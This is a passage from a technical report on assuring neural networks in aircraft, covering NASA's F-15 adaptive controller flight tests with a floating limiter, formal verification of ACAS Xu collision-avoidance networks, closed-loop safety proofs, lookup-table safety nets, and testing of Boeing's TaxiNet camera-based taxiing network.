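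Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, state that such a proof guarantees that the tracking error and the weights stay within bounds. But Burken and Larson (2009), in *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results*, report that the project's attempt to use Lyapunov methods for verification "was not conclusive". Both statements may be true, because a theorem about an idealised algorithm does not automatically apply to an aircraft with dead zones, capped weights and control surfaces with limited range and speed. Even if the theorem does apply, a bounded error can be too large for the pilot.

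### A limit on what the network could command

In the end, the engineers argued for safety by restricting the network's authority. The network ran on a single computer, while the basic flight controls ran on four redundant ones. NASA graded the software in the four flight computers as Class A and the network's as Class B, which the 2002 guide associates with experimental vehicles. According to Burken and Larson, the engineers assumed that the network's output might go "hard over" at any time, jumping to an extreme value and staying there. The pilots would accept a resulting disturbance from steady flight of at most 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity.

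The first safeguard was a monitor that switched the network off when the aircraft exceeded set limits on quantities such as speed, attitude and acceleration. In simulation, it reacted far too slowly. When engineers inserted a sudden full pitch-up command, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. With a similar command in roll, the monitor never triggered, because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit.

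They therefore added a "floating limiter" to the four flight computers. It places a window around the network's current command, within which the command can change at any speed. The window slowly re-centres on the command. If the command reaches the edge of the window, the limiter holds it there, stops the network's learning and starts a timer. If the command is still there when the timer runs out, the limiter disengages the network, and the conventional controls fade in over one second. Reaching a wider, fixed limit disengages the network immediately.

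For pitch, Larson and colleagues list a window setting of 52 degrees per second squared, a maximum window movement of 90 degrees per second squared each second, and a timer of 0.1 seconds. A sudden full command could therefore shift the output by no more than 52 + 0.1 × 90, or about 61, before the network disengaged, while the fixed limit was 300. In the simulation that had reached 10.5 g, the floating limiter held the aircraft to about 2.3 g. The limiter still allowed large changes if they were slow, and the network needed these to rebalance the aircraft after a failure.

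Engineers also had to protect the aircraft's structure, because recovering from a failure puts the control surfaces in unusual combinations of positions. Larson and colleagues describe simulating each manoeuvre repeatedly and inserting a sudden full command half a second later in each run, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. If a structural load exceeded 80% of its design limit in any run, the engineers did not fly the test unless further simulation with recorded pilot inputs cleared it.

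Accounts differ on whether the flight computers also monitored these loads. Burken and Larson list a monitor that would disengage the network if any of about 40 modelled loads exceeded its limit. Bomben and colleagues report that engineers tried to install one, but the flight control processor did not have enough memory. They add that the loads model was not accurate enough for an onboard monitor anyway. For the 2006 flights, they say, engineers used the model to predict loads before each flight and to watch them from the control room. Their account is probably right for those flights, since it explains why the plan changed.

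Burken and Larson report that the floating limiter disengaged the network 14 times. Bomben and colleagues saw no unnecessary disengagements in normal flying and a few disengagements when the pilots flew aggressively. Neither account makes clear how often the network was doing something wrong, so the 14 disengagements are evidence that the limiter worked, but not of how many accidents it prevented.

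This was a form of runtime assurance, with the conventional controls as the backup. It works the same way whether a bad command comes from a broken chip, a coding mistake or a poor set of weights, so the safety argument doesn't depend on what the network has learned. But the limiter checks only the size and speed of commands, so a network can stay within the allowed range and still make the aircraft harder to fly by sending small, quick commands.

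### Two pilots and a jammed tail surface

The F-15's stabilators, its movable horizontal tail surfaces, provide most of its control in pitch and roll. To simulate a failure, the flight computers froze the left stabilator at 0, 2 or 4 degrees from its trim position, where it sat in steady flight. Moving the stick forwards or backwards then produced more roll than pitch. Two test pilots flew in formation with an F-18 at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75, trying to keep their wingtip lined up with its canopy. They scored the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Scores of 1 to 3 count as Level 1, 4 to 6 as Level 2 and 7 to 9 as Level 3.

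They also rated any tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and make it swing more. On that scale, too, higher is worse. With no failure and no network, both pilots scored fine tracking at 2. With the failures, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report these scores:

| Left surface frozen at | Pilot | Fine tracking, network off | Fine tracking, network on | Oscillation, network off | Oscillation, network on |
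|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | A | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4, later 3 | 4, falling to 3 |
| Trim | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll | 4 | 2 in pitch, 4 in roll |
| −2 degrees | A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| −2 degrees | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll | 2 | 2 in pitch, 5 in roll |
| −4 degrees | A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| −4 degrees | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll | 2 | 2 in pitch, 2 in roll |

NASA had challenged the team to demonstrate an improvement of one full level, and these scores do not show that consistently. Pilot A's first score of 5 put the failed aircraft at Level 2, and his score of 3 with the network put it at Level 1. But an unrelated fault ended the first flight before he could try the network, and when he repeated the failure on a later day, he also scored it 3 without the network.

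The pilots had learned to fly the damaged aircraft. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the pilots were unconsciously moving the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll. The pilots usually flew each failure without the network first, so the practice they gained should have favoured the network in the comparison. Bomben and colleagues recommend using guest pilots who have not practised on the milder failures.

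The network helped most clearly when pilot A flew with the surface frozen at −2 degrees. It reduced the roll caused by a pitch command by about 30% at the frequency that mattered most, and the aircraft responded more quickly in pitch. "I don't feel the coupling," he said. Pilot B gave the same failure a 7 for roll tracking because of oscillation.

A second task, tracking a target through a 3 g turn, also gave inconclusive results. With the surface at trim, pilot A's score for moving onto the target improved from 5 to 3. With the surface at −2 degrees, pilot B's scores for fine tracking worsened from 2.5 to 6 in pitch and from 3 to 6 in roll. Bomben and colleagues conclude that the network reduced coupling somewhat but made the aircraft much more prone to oscillation in pitch.

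### Tracing the roll oscillation

Without the network, the three frozen positions should have felt almost the same to the pilots once the aircraft had rebalanced. Pilot B's roll scores of 7, 7 and 4 therefore suggested that the network had learned different weights in each case. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes entered the weights recorded at the end of each run as constants in a mathematical model of the aircraft, then changed them one at a time.

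Most of the trouble came from one weight, which fed the roll command into the pitch controls and had reached 0.33 in the −2 degree case. This weight reduced the pitching that roll commands caused, but it also distorted the roll response, which dropped sharply when the pilot moved the stick quickly. Setting the weight to zero in the model made the roll response look normal again but brought back the unwanted pitching.

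A second weight, which strengthened the roll command, could have fixed the problem without this drawback. Its value in flight was −0.15, and moving it to its limit of −0.5 in the model restored the desired roll response. In the −4 degree flight, this weight had a stronger value and offset the harmful weight, which explains why pilot B had no oscillation.

The dead zones prevented the network from making this correction. Flying in formation mostly involves pitch, so the roll errors stayed below the learning threshold even while pilot B was fighting a roll oscillation. The pitch network had learned a correction with a side effect in roll, and the roll network never received an error large enough to respond to. The fault was therefore in a constant that engineers had set by hand, using simulated flights of an undamaged aircraft. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes recommend smaller dead zones but warn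 that these could make the system too sensitive.

### Better stability, but no settled weights

The best evidence for the network comes from a second kind of failure. The F-15's canards normally keep the aircraft stable by moving with the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing. Engineers multiplied this response by a negative number, which made the aircraft less stable in pitch. Bosworth found that with a multiplier of −1.5 and the network off, the gain of the pitch control loop could fall by only 1.7 decibels (about 18%) before the aircraft became unstable. With the network on, it could fall by 5.0 decibels (about 44%). The phase margin, which measures how much extra lag the loop can tolerate, rose from 17 to 46 degrees.

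Bosworth calculated these margins with the weights fixed at their average values during the measurement, but in flight they kept changing. When the pilot repeated the test manoeuvre at −1.5, the weights moved again, and one reached its limit. The changes made the aircraft follow the reference model more closely, but they also kept raising the loop gain, which reduces the margin against fast oscillations and could eventually excite structural vibrations. The learning rule responds only to tracking error, so it does not react to a shrinking stability margin until oscillations begin. Bosworth suggests including the stability margin in the learning rule, or letting the system relax the reference model when the aircraft can no longer match it.

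Scores were again mixed in milder tests, which used a multiplier of −0.5. In formation flight, pilot A's oscillation rating improved from 4 to 1 with the network on. In the 3 g turn, pilot B found pitch control slightly better and sideways control worse.

### From a flight test to a certificate

The flights support the claim that engineers can bound the harm done by a learning network they cannot verify. They do not show that the network reliably helps a pilot, which would be the only reason to install it.

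Even the bound does not transfer easily from the experiment to everyday use. The tests simulated the damage, so when the limiter disengaged the network, the pilot got back a healthy aircraft with conventional controls. If a tail surface had really jammed, the pilot would have had to fly a damaged aircraft with conventional controls, which is the situation the network was supposed to improve. An operational system would need either a backup that can handle the damage or strong evidence that the network will not be disengaged when the pilot depends on it.

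Bomben and colleagues had to tune the design extensively, often with pilots in the simulator, before it worked across the whole range of flight conditions. They write that this "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". If engineers tune a system against the failures they can think of, good results on those failures are weak evidence of how it will handle others.

NASA continued its flight research on adaptive control with a modified F/A-18, the Full-scale Advanced Systems Testbed. Engineers again ran the experimental control laws on research computers separate from the production flight control processors. This work did not certify an adaptive controller for routine use.

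## Collision avoidance: from proofs about a network to proofs about a flight

Engineers on the F-15 could not predict what a network would learn, so they limited the harm it could do. Work on collision avoidance returned to fixed networks with a table as the reference, as in the fuel gauge, but these networks output instructions to turn an aircraft.

A collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and advises the pilot, or the autopilot of an unmanned aircraft, how to manoeuvre when one comes too close. All large commercial aircraft carry one, called TCAS. For its successor, ACAS X, engineers describe encounters as a Markov decision process instead of writing the rules for giving advice by hand. This model lists the possible situations, the actions available in each and the probability of each next situation, and it assigns penalties to outcomes such as near collisions and unnecessary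 alerts. A computer then works out how good each action is in each situation and stores the scores in a large table.

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises on turns. It has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's direction and relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It chooses among five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second.

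The table takes up more than 2 GB, even after engineers reduced it by a factor of about 180. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), an aircraft would need at least 4 GiB of memory to use it, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian (2018) replaced the table with neural networks that need a thousandth of the storage. The early prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the other five inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 units and produces five scores, the lowest of which marks the best advisory. Each network has 13,305 weights, so at four bytes per weight, all 45 fit in 2.4 MB.

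### How a verifier works

Engineers had tested the earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that simulations cannot rule out a wrong advisory between the tested points. The grid method from the fuel gauge limits how far a network's output can differ from a table, but a small error in two scores can change which advisory ranks first. Their program, Reluplex, proves stated properties for every input in a given range. The name comes from ReLU, the function max(0, x) that each unit applies to its sum.

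They illustrate the problem with a network that has one input, x, and two internal units:

- h₁ = max(0, x)
- h₂ = max(0, −x)
- y = h₁ + h₂

(They describe the output as always equal to the input, which is true only when x is not negative. Otherwise y is −x.)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. A verifier searches for a counterexample, and if it can show that none exists, the property holds. The quickest method is bound propagation, which carries ranges through the network layer by layer. If x is between −1 and 1, so is −x. Then h₁ and h₂ are each between 0 and 1, so y is between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to prove the property because the calculation allows h₁ and h₂ to be 1 at the same time, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

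The verifier can then split the problem into two cases, according to whether the first unit is on or off:

- If x ≥ 0, the first unit is on and h₁ = x. Since −x is at most 0, h₂ = 0. Then y = x, which is at most 1.
- If x ≤ 0, the first unit is off and h₁ = 0. Since −x is between 0 and 1, h₂ = −x. Then y = −x, which is also at most 1.

Neither case reaches 1.5, so the property holds for all infinitely many inputs. Two units have four on/off combinations, but two cases were enough because the narrower range for x also determined whether the second unit was on or off.

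Newer verifiers can often avoid the split by carrying straight-line bounds instead of plain ranges. When x is between −1 and 1, max(0, x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) is never above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds gives y ≤ 1, because the x terms cancel. The plain ranges were too loose because they didn't reflect that both units depend on the same x.

In a larger network, fixing every unit as on or off leaves only linear constraints. The simplex method, a standard procedure for such constraints, then either finds a solution or shows that there is none. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a verifier must avoid examining most of them.

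Reluplex does this by splitting as late as possible. It sets every value in the network to zero and then repairs any inconsistencies. Suppose the question is whether y can be between 0.5 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1. Reluplex raises y to 0.5, which requires h₁ to be 0.5, so x must also be 0.5. The second unit's sum is then −0.5, so h₂ stays at 0. All the values are now consistent, so Reluplex has found a solution without splitting. It splits on a unit only after repairing that unit five times.

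### Why some networks will always be slow to verify

Katz and colleagues prove that this kind of verification is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but nobody has found a method that solves any of these problems quickly in every case, and a method that did so for one could be used to solve them all quickly.

The proof translates a standard problem from this group, called 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. The translation uses 1 for true and 0 for false, and calculates this clause as

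1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one of its three parts is true and 0 otherwise. The network then adds up the n results. A verifier that can decide whether this sum ever reaches n has solved the 3-SAT problem.

Network inputs are real numbers, so the translation must also exclude values such as 0.5. The extra units that Katz and colleagues give for this purpose do not exclude 0.5, but this is easy to fix. For an input x between 0 and 1, requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to equal zero leaves only the values 0 and 1, so the result still holds.

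NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so a verifier can still be fast on a particular network, but developers cannot promise an answer in reasonable time for the next one.

### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks; 4 timed out | 110 hours |
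| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-ranked advisory | Proved for 1 network; false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5.4 hours |
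| If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | Timed out on 1 network | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for 1 network | 11 hours |
| The advice is consistent in a given region (three properties) | Each proved for 1 network | 5.5 to 50 hours |

These networks were much larger than earlier verifiers could handle. In a separate comparison, Katz and colleagues tested five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about two of the networks, with a four-hour limit. The best solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each. Reluplex often needed to split on only about 10% of the units to settle all the others.

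Proof time grows quickly with the range of inputs covered. Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to the inputs could change the advisory. For one test point, the proof took 6 seconds when each input could change by up to 0.01 (on the network's scale) and about four hours when each could change by up to 0.1.

The two false properties led to different responses. In the "weak left" counterexample, the network disagreed with the table. Engineers had seen the same discrepancy in simulations and planned to fix it by retraining. The 35 networks that ranked "clear of conflict" worst did not lead to any such change. The researchers judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. They may be right, but accepting the behaviour means that the original property was not a real requirement.

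### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The ACAS Xu networks became a standard test for verifiers and are still part of the annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 11 teams with 13 tools, and 30 benchmarks containing 3,618 problems. The time limits for the 186 ACAS Xu problems now average less than two minutes per problem. In 2017, Reluplex needed more than two and a half hours per network for the first property in the table above.

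The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. But a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some properties for that classifier let only a single pixel change, while an ACAS Xu property can cover a large part of the input range. Complicated designs are also hard to verify. The competition includes two vision transformers (a type of image network), but their designers cut them down to two or three layers and about 70,000 weights. Both classify only about 60% of their test images correctly, and the properties let each pixel change by only 1/255 of its range. A problem's inclusion in the competition shows only that someone considers it worth attempting. Tools may fail to solve it in time, in which case they score zero.

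α,β-CROWN, led by a team at the University of Illinois, won in 2026. It combines straight-line bounds with case splitting and runs on graphics processors, which can work on many cases at once. Second place went to vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is also software, and a bug in it can produce a false proof. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so a single mistake cancels 15 successes. If a tool claims that a property is false, the organisers can check the claim by running the network on the tool's counterexample. They have no similar check for a claim that a property holds, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample.

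For this reason, one image benchmark keeps some problems with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total. Another benchmark exists only to test the verifiers. The transformer benchmark leaves out most problems with known counterexamples, and its designers warn that it may not expose unsound tools.

The 2026 entries show several ways a tool can go wrong. A late bug made one tool, Agate, return invalid counterexamples. SobolBox sometimes reports that a property holds only because it searched for violations and found none, and its developer describes these answers as unsound. The old file format for properties had no precise grammar, so each team wrote its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different versions of the format. The competition introduced a stricter format in 2026.

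Rounding is a more fundamental problem because most proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round nearly every result, both in the verifier and in the aircraft. Exact arithmetic would have made Reluplex at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used ordinary rounded arithmetic. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt the equations if it exceeded 10⁻⁶. They acknowledge that these checks increase confidence but do not guarantee a correct answer.

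The competition's organisers used to accept counterexamples slightly outside the permitted limits, to allow for rounding. In the two-unit example, y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. But with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, a tool could offer x = 1.0001 as a counterexample, and two tools with opposite answers could both count as correct. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the limits exactly. A counterexample whose output falls short of a violation by up to 0.0001 still earns points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because the program they use to run the networks also rounds.

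Katz and colleagues suggest that verifiers could write out each proof in a form that a separate program can check. That seems the most promising remedy, since engineers would then need to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

### Correct advisories and an unsafe flight

Even a perfect verifier could not show that a flight is safe by proving the properties in the Reluplex table. These properties are open-loop, because each concerns a single advisory, and ACAS Xu gives a new one every second. Suppose an intruder is straight ahead and the network alternates between "weak left" and "weak right". It satisfies the proved property every time because it never advises "clear of conflict", but the aircraft never turns more than 1.5 degrees from its original course. Showing that the flight is safe requires a closed-loop proof, which covers the whole encounter.

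Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that flights would be safe across the full range of speeds and directions. They made favourable assumptions: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory immediately and exactly, both it and the intruder fly at constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. They also checked for collisions only once a second. A system that is safe in practice should certainly be safe under these conditions. They counted a collision if the two aircraft were at the same altitude and within 500 feet of each other.

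Their method rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network runs. The network then gives the same advisory for every state in a grid cell, so one run per cell shows what it will do. The method never analyses the units inside the network, so it works for any type or size of network. It has four steps:

1. Divide all the possible collision states into small cells.
2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the advisory in force.
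3. Run the network on each rounded state in that earlier region, and keep those for which it would have given that advisory.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, which is beyond the system's range.

If no earlier states remain for any cell, no encounter can end in a collision, so the rounded system is safe. If the search gets beyond 60,760 feet, it has found an encounter that starts at a safe distance and ends in a collision. Bak and Tran then replay that encounter without rounding and, if the aircraft no longer collide, repeat the search with smaller cells.

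| Speed of the system's own aircraft | Cell size | Collision cells | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 500 ft, 100 ft/s, 1.5° | 1,267,200 | Collisions, usually found in under a minute |
| 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s | 250 ft, 50 ft/s, 1.5° | 3.7 million | Proved safe in about 32 minutes |
| 950 to 1,000 ft/s | Reduced in steps | – | Collision at 964.1 ft/s |
| 200 ft/s, with the intruder at 185 ft/s | 250 ft, 1.5° | 38,400 | Proved safe in 60.6 seconds |

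The collisions in the table also occurred without rounding, so they are faults in the prototype itself. In one, the networks advise a turn as soon as the intruder comes within the system's range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range. In another, a faster intruder approaches from behind, and the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turn it back into that path. A third collision seems to come from how the networks represent direction. A few seconds before impact, the intruder's direction passes from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction but opposite ends of the input range, and the advisory changes from "weak left" to "strong right".

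The experiments do not separate errors introduced by the networks from errors already in the table. The limited range, for example, may well have affected both.

The proof of safety covers few real flights because it applies only to speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 590 to 710 knots), which is faster than airliners cruise and far faster than most unmanned aircraft fly. The proof also applies only to the rounded system, so an aircraft would have to round its inputs in the same way to be covered.

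To test how likely simulations were to find these problems, Bak and Tran also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with random starting conditions. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 collisions. When they started at different altitudes and converged, the average was only 0.07 per batch, so roughly 93% of such batches would contain no collisions. The simulations also missed collisions at higher speeds. In 150 million converging encounters, the fastest aircraft to collide was flying at 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

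Another problem is that engineers usually score simulations by comparing the number of near collisions with and without the system. A system that prevents many collisions will score well even if it causes new ones, as in the case of the intruder from behind.

Other researchers had verified a simplified, open-source system called HorizontalCAS by working forwards. Their method allowed for sensor errors and pilot delay, which Bak and Tran's does not. But it took 227 processor hours for one fixed pair of speeds, even though the networks were smaller. Working forwards also overestimates where the aircraft can go, so a predicted collision may not be real.

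Bak and Tran argue that their method avoids the rounding errors that can make network verifiers unsound, because it only runs the network. This is largely true of the network, but their program also uses rounded arithmetic to calculate the aircraft's earlier positions.

### Storing the network's mistakes

If a network replaces a table, engineers can also compare the two directly at every point in the table. They can then build a safety net, a small additional table that stores the correct advisory for each point the network gets wrong. The system rounds its inputs to the nearest grid point. If that point is in the safety net, the system gives the stored advisory. Otherwise, it runs the network. The combination agrees with the original table at every grid point, however inaccurate the network is, though a more accurate network needs a smaller safety net.

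Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center published a study of this approach in August 2026. They used HorizontalCAS and its vertical counterpart, VerticalCAS, which are simplified systems based on early ACAS X prototypes. They trained the networks on the entire table and tested them on the same data. This is acceptable here because the system never uses the network on an input outside the table, though it would normally hide how a network performs on new data. They also trained the networks to pick the best advisory instead of reproducing all the scores, which greatly reduced mistakes in small networks.

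The size of the safety net is the number of grid points, multiplied by the share the network gets wrong and the number of bytes per stored entry:

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share handled correctly by the networks | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored entries (calculated) | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
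| Bytes per entry | about 210 | about 280 |
| Safety net, calculated | 1.5 MiB | 217 MiB |
| Safety net, reported | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Networks, reported | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Whole system, reported | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB that a table for ACAS X would need, which makes the horizontal system almost 1,000 times smaller. But the 4 GiB figure is for a much larger table. Since the safety net rounds every input to a grid point and returns only an advisory, a list of the best advisory at each grid point would give the same output. At one byte per point, the list would take 2.1 MiB for the horizontal system and 34.8 MiB for the vertical one, which is less than the system with networks takes in each case.

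The problem is the storage format, in which each 280-byte entry takes as much space as 280 points in the plain list. The vertical networks would save space only if they got fewer than one point in 280 wrong, but they get about one in 45 wrong. Christensen and colleagues propose a 17-byte entry, which they estimate would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB. That is smaller than the plain list, unless the list packs two advisories into each byte.

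### How far the guarantee reaches

The guarantee applies only at the grid points. HorizontalCAS has a grid point every 9 degrees of direction, so rounding to the nearest one can shift an intruder's direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At 48,000 feet, that shifts its calculated position sideways by nearly 3,800 feet. The original system interpolates between the scores at neighbouring grid points, so its advice can differ from the safety net's for the same encounter. Engineers would also need to repeat the check on the aircraft's processor. If two advisories have almost equal scores, small differences in arithmetic rounding could change the network's output at a grid point where it was correct on the researchers' workstation.

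An earlier version, which Mathieu Damour and colleagues published in 2021, covers the space between the grid points. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, the researchers divided the inputs into 304,000 three-dimensional boxes with corners at the table's grid values. They then used a verifier to check that every advisory the network could give within each box was consistent with the table. They first tried a fast method based on bounds, then used Reluplex and another solver for the boxes it could not settle. Any box without a proof went into the safety net. This guarantee is stronger because it covers every input in the box, but it depends on the verifiers being correct. It also covered only one pair of speeds and aircraft with no vertical separation.

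The 2026 study is similarly restricted. In HorizontalCAS, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, while the standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable grid for the full system would have about 1.2 billion points for each combination of time and previous advisory, compared with 53,792 in HorizontalCAS. If the networks still got 0.35% of them wrong, each combination would need 4.2 million stored entries. In the present format, these would take about 880 MB, more than the flight management computer's entire memory. HorizontalCAS has 40 such combinations. A plain list would take even more space, at 1.2 GB per combination, so a network could save space at this scale. The researchers describe their results as a demonstration of the method, not as an estimate for a certified system.

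Agreement with the table also does not prove that the table is safe. Christensen and colleagues treat the table as the formal specification and argue on that basis that the exhaustive check meets several European certification objectives. But a safety net will reproduce any advisory in the table that leads to a collision. One could use Bak and Tran's backward search to look for such advisories, and it suits a safety net well because the system already rounds its inputs to a grid.

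## A camera network that steers a taxiing aircraft

TaxiNet is a prototype network that Boeing developed for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, and did not intend for service. It takes a photograph as input, whereas each collision avoidance network takes five numbers, and a table gives the right answer for any combination of them. A camera on the aircraft's right wing photographs the runway ahead. The network uses each picture to estimate the aircraft's offset (its distance left or right of the centre line) and its heading (the angle between its nose and that line). A hand-written controller converts the two estimates into a steering angle, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture.

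### No formula for a runway

A TaxiNet picture has 360 by 200 pixels with three colour values each, or 216,000 numbers. Inputs this large are difficult for a verifier, but a more basic problem is specifying which inputs a proof must cover. For collision avoidance, an engineer can specify them as ranges of distance, angle and speed. For TaxiNet, a useful proof would show that the network's estimate is close to 2 metres for every picture of this runway taken 2 metres from the centre line. However, nobody has a formula that separates the arrays that show a runway from those that do not. Covering every possible array would not help either, because almost all of them are meaningless noise, and the network's response to noise does not matter.

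In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) explain that researchers have mostly addressed a narrower question, by proving that small changes to the pixels of one real picture cannot change the output much. The set of altered pictures is exactly defined, but it leaves out most of what happens on a runway, such as skid marks or changes in the light, which alter many pixels by a large amount.

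### Searching a simulator for failures

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, a team from the University of California and Boeing, specified the scene for each test rather than the camera images. They used six parameters: the aircraft's starting position (two numbers) and heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. The X-Plane flight simulator then drew the camera's view and moved the aircraft according to the controller's commands.

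Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line. Because many tests started up to 8 metres away and up to 30 degrees off course, the team gave the aircraft 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres and required it to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. The team's toolkit, VerifAI, gives each run a score that is positive for a pass and negative for a failure, and whose size is the margin. A search program can use these scores to find conditions where the system nearly fails, and then conditions where it fails.

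In this case random sampling was enough to give the team plenty of failures to study. Across about 4,000 runs, the aircraft met the requirement in 55.2% and left the runway in 9.1%. The tests deliberately included extreme starting positions, so these percentages are not estimates of how often TaxiNet would fail in use.

Plotting the scores against each parameter revealed several causes of poor performance. The network did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also steered the aircraft off the runway when a run started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along, where another runway crosses and hides the painted lines. Scores were also poor at two or three in the afternoon under a clear sky, which was harder to explain because the picture is bright and sharp then. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during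 the afternoon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations in the scores disappeared. They also repeated failed runs using the true offset and heading instead of the network's estimates. Every repeated run passed, so the fault lay in the network, not the controller.

They then trained new versions on the same number of pictures, chosen in different ways:

| Training pictures | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
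|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random samples of all the test conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| The same conditions, sampled more evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra pictures of the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version scored best overall but did worse than the other two retrained versions on the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the team trained the version that had passed 82% of its runs further on extra pictures of the crossing, and its pass rate fell to 73%. Littlewood and Strigini described this danger for repairs in general, and it is worse in a network because engineers cannot restrict a repair to the part that handles crossings.

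Fremont and colleagues write that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system. Even so, their method is the most informative one tried on TaxiNet, because it produces failures that an engineer can examine and explain. But it searches only conditions that someone has parameterized and the simulator can render, and like any testing, it cannot prove that no failures remain.

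### A second network in place of the camera

Sydney Katz and colleagues at Stanford University wanted a proof, so they needed an exactly defined set of pictures. They used a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator produces pictures, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. As both networks improve, the generator's pictures look more like real ones.

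Their generator takes four numbers. Two are the aircraft's offset and heading. The other two have no assigned meaning and account for differences between pictures taken from the same position, such as how much of a centre line dash is in view. The researchers trained it on 10,000 simulator pictures and then connected its output directly to the input of the network they wanted to verify. The combined network takes four numbers and produces estimates for steering, so its inputs have simple ranges again, and the methods from collision avoidance apply. The proof has four steps:

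1. Divide the possible offsets and headings into 128 × 128, or 16,384, cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree.
2. For each cell, use a verifier to find the smallest and largest steering angles that any picture from the generator could produce there.
3. Calculate every cell that the aircraft could occupy one time step later with any steering angle in that range.
4. Follow these links from cell to cell to see whether any of them lead off the runway.

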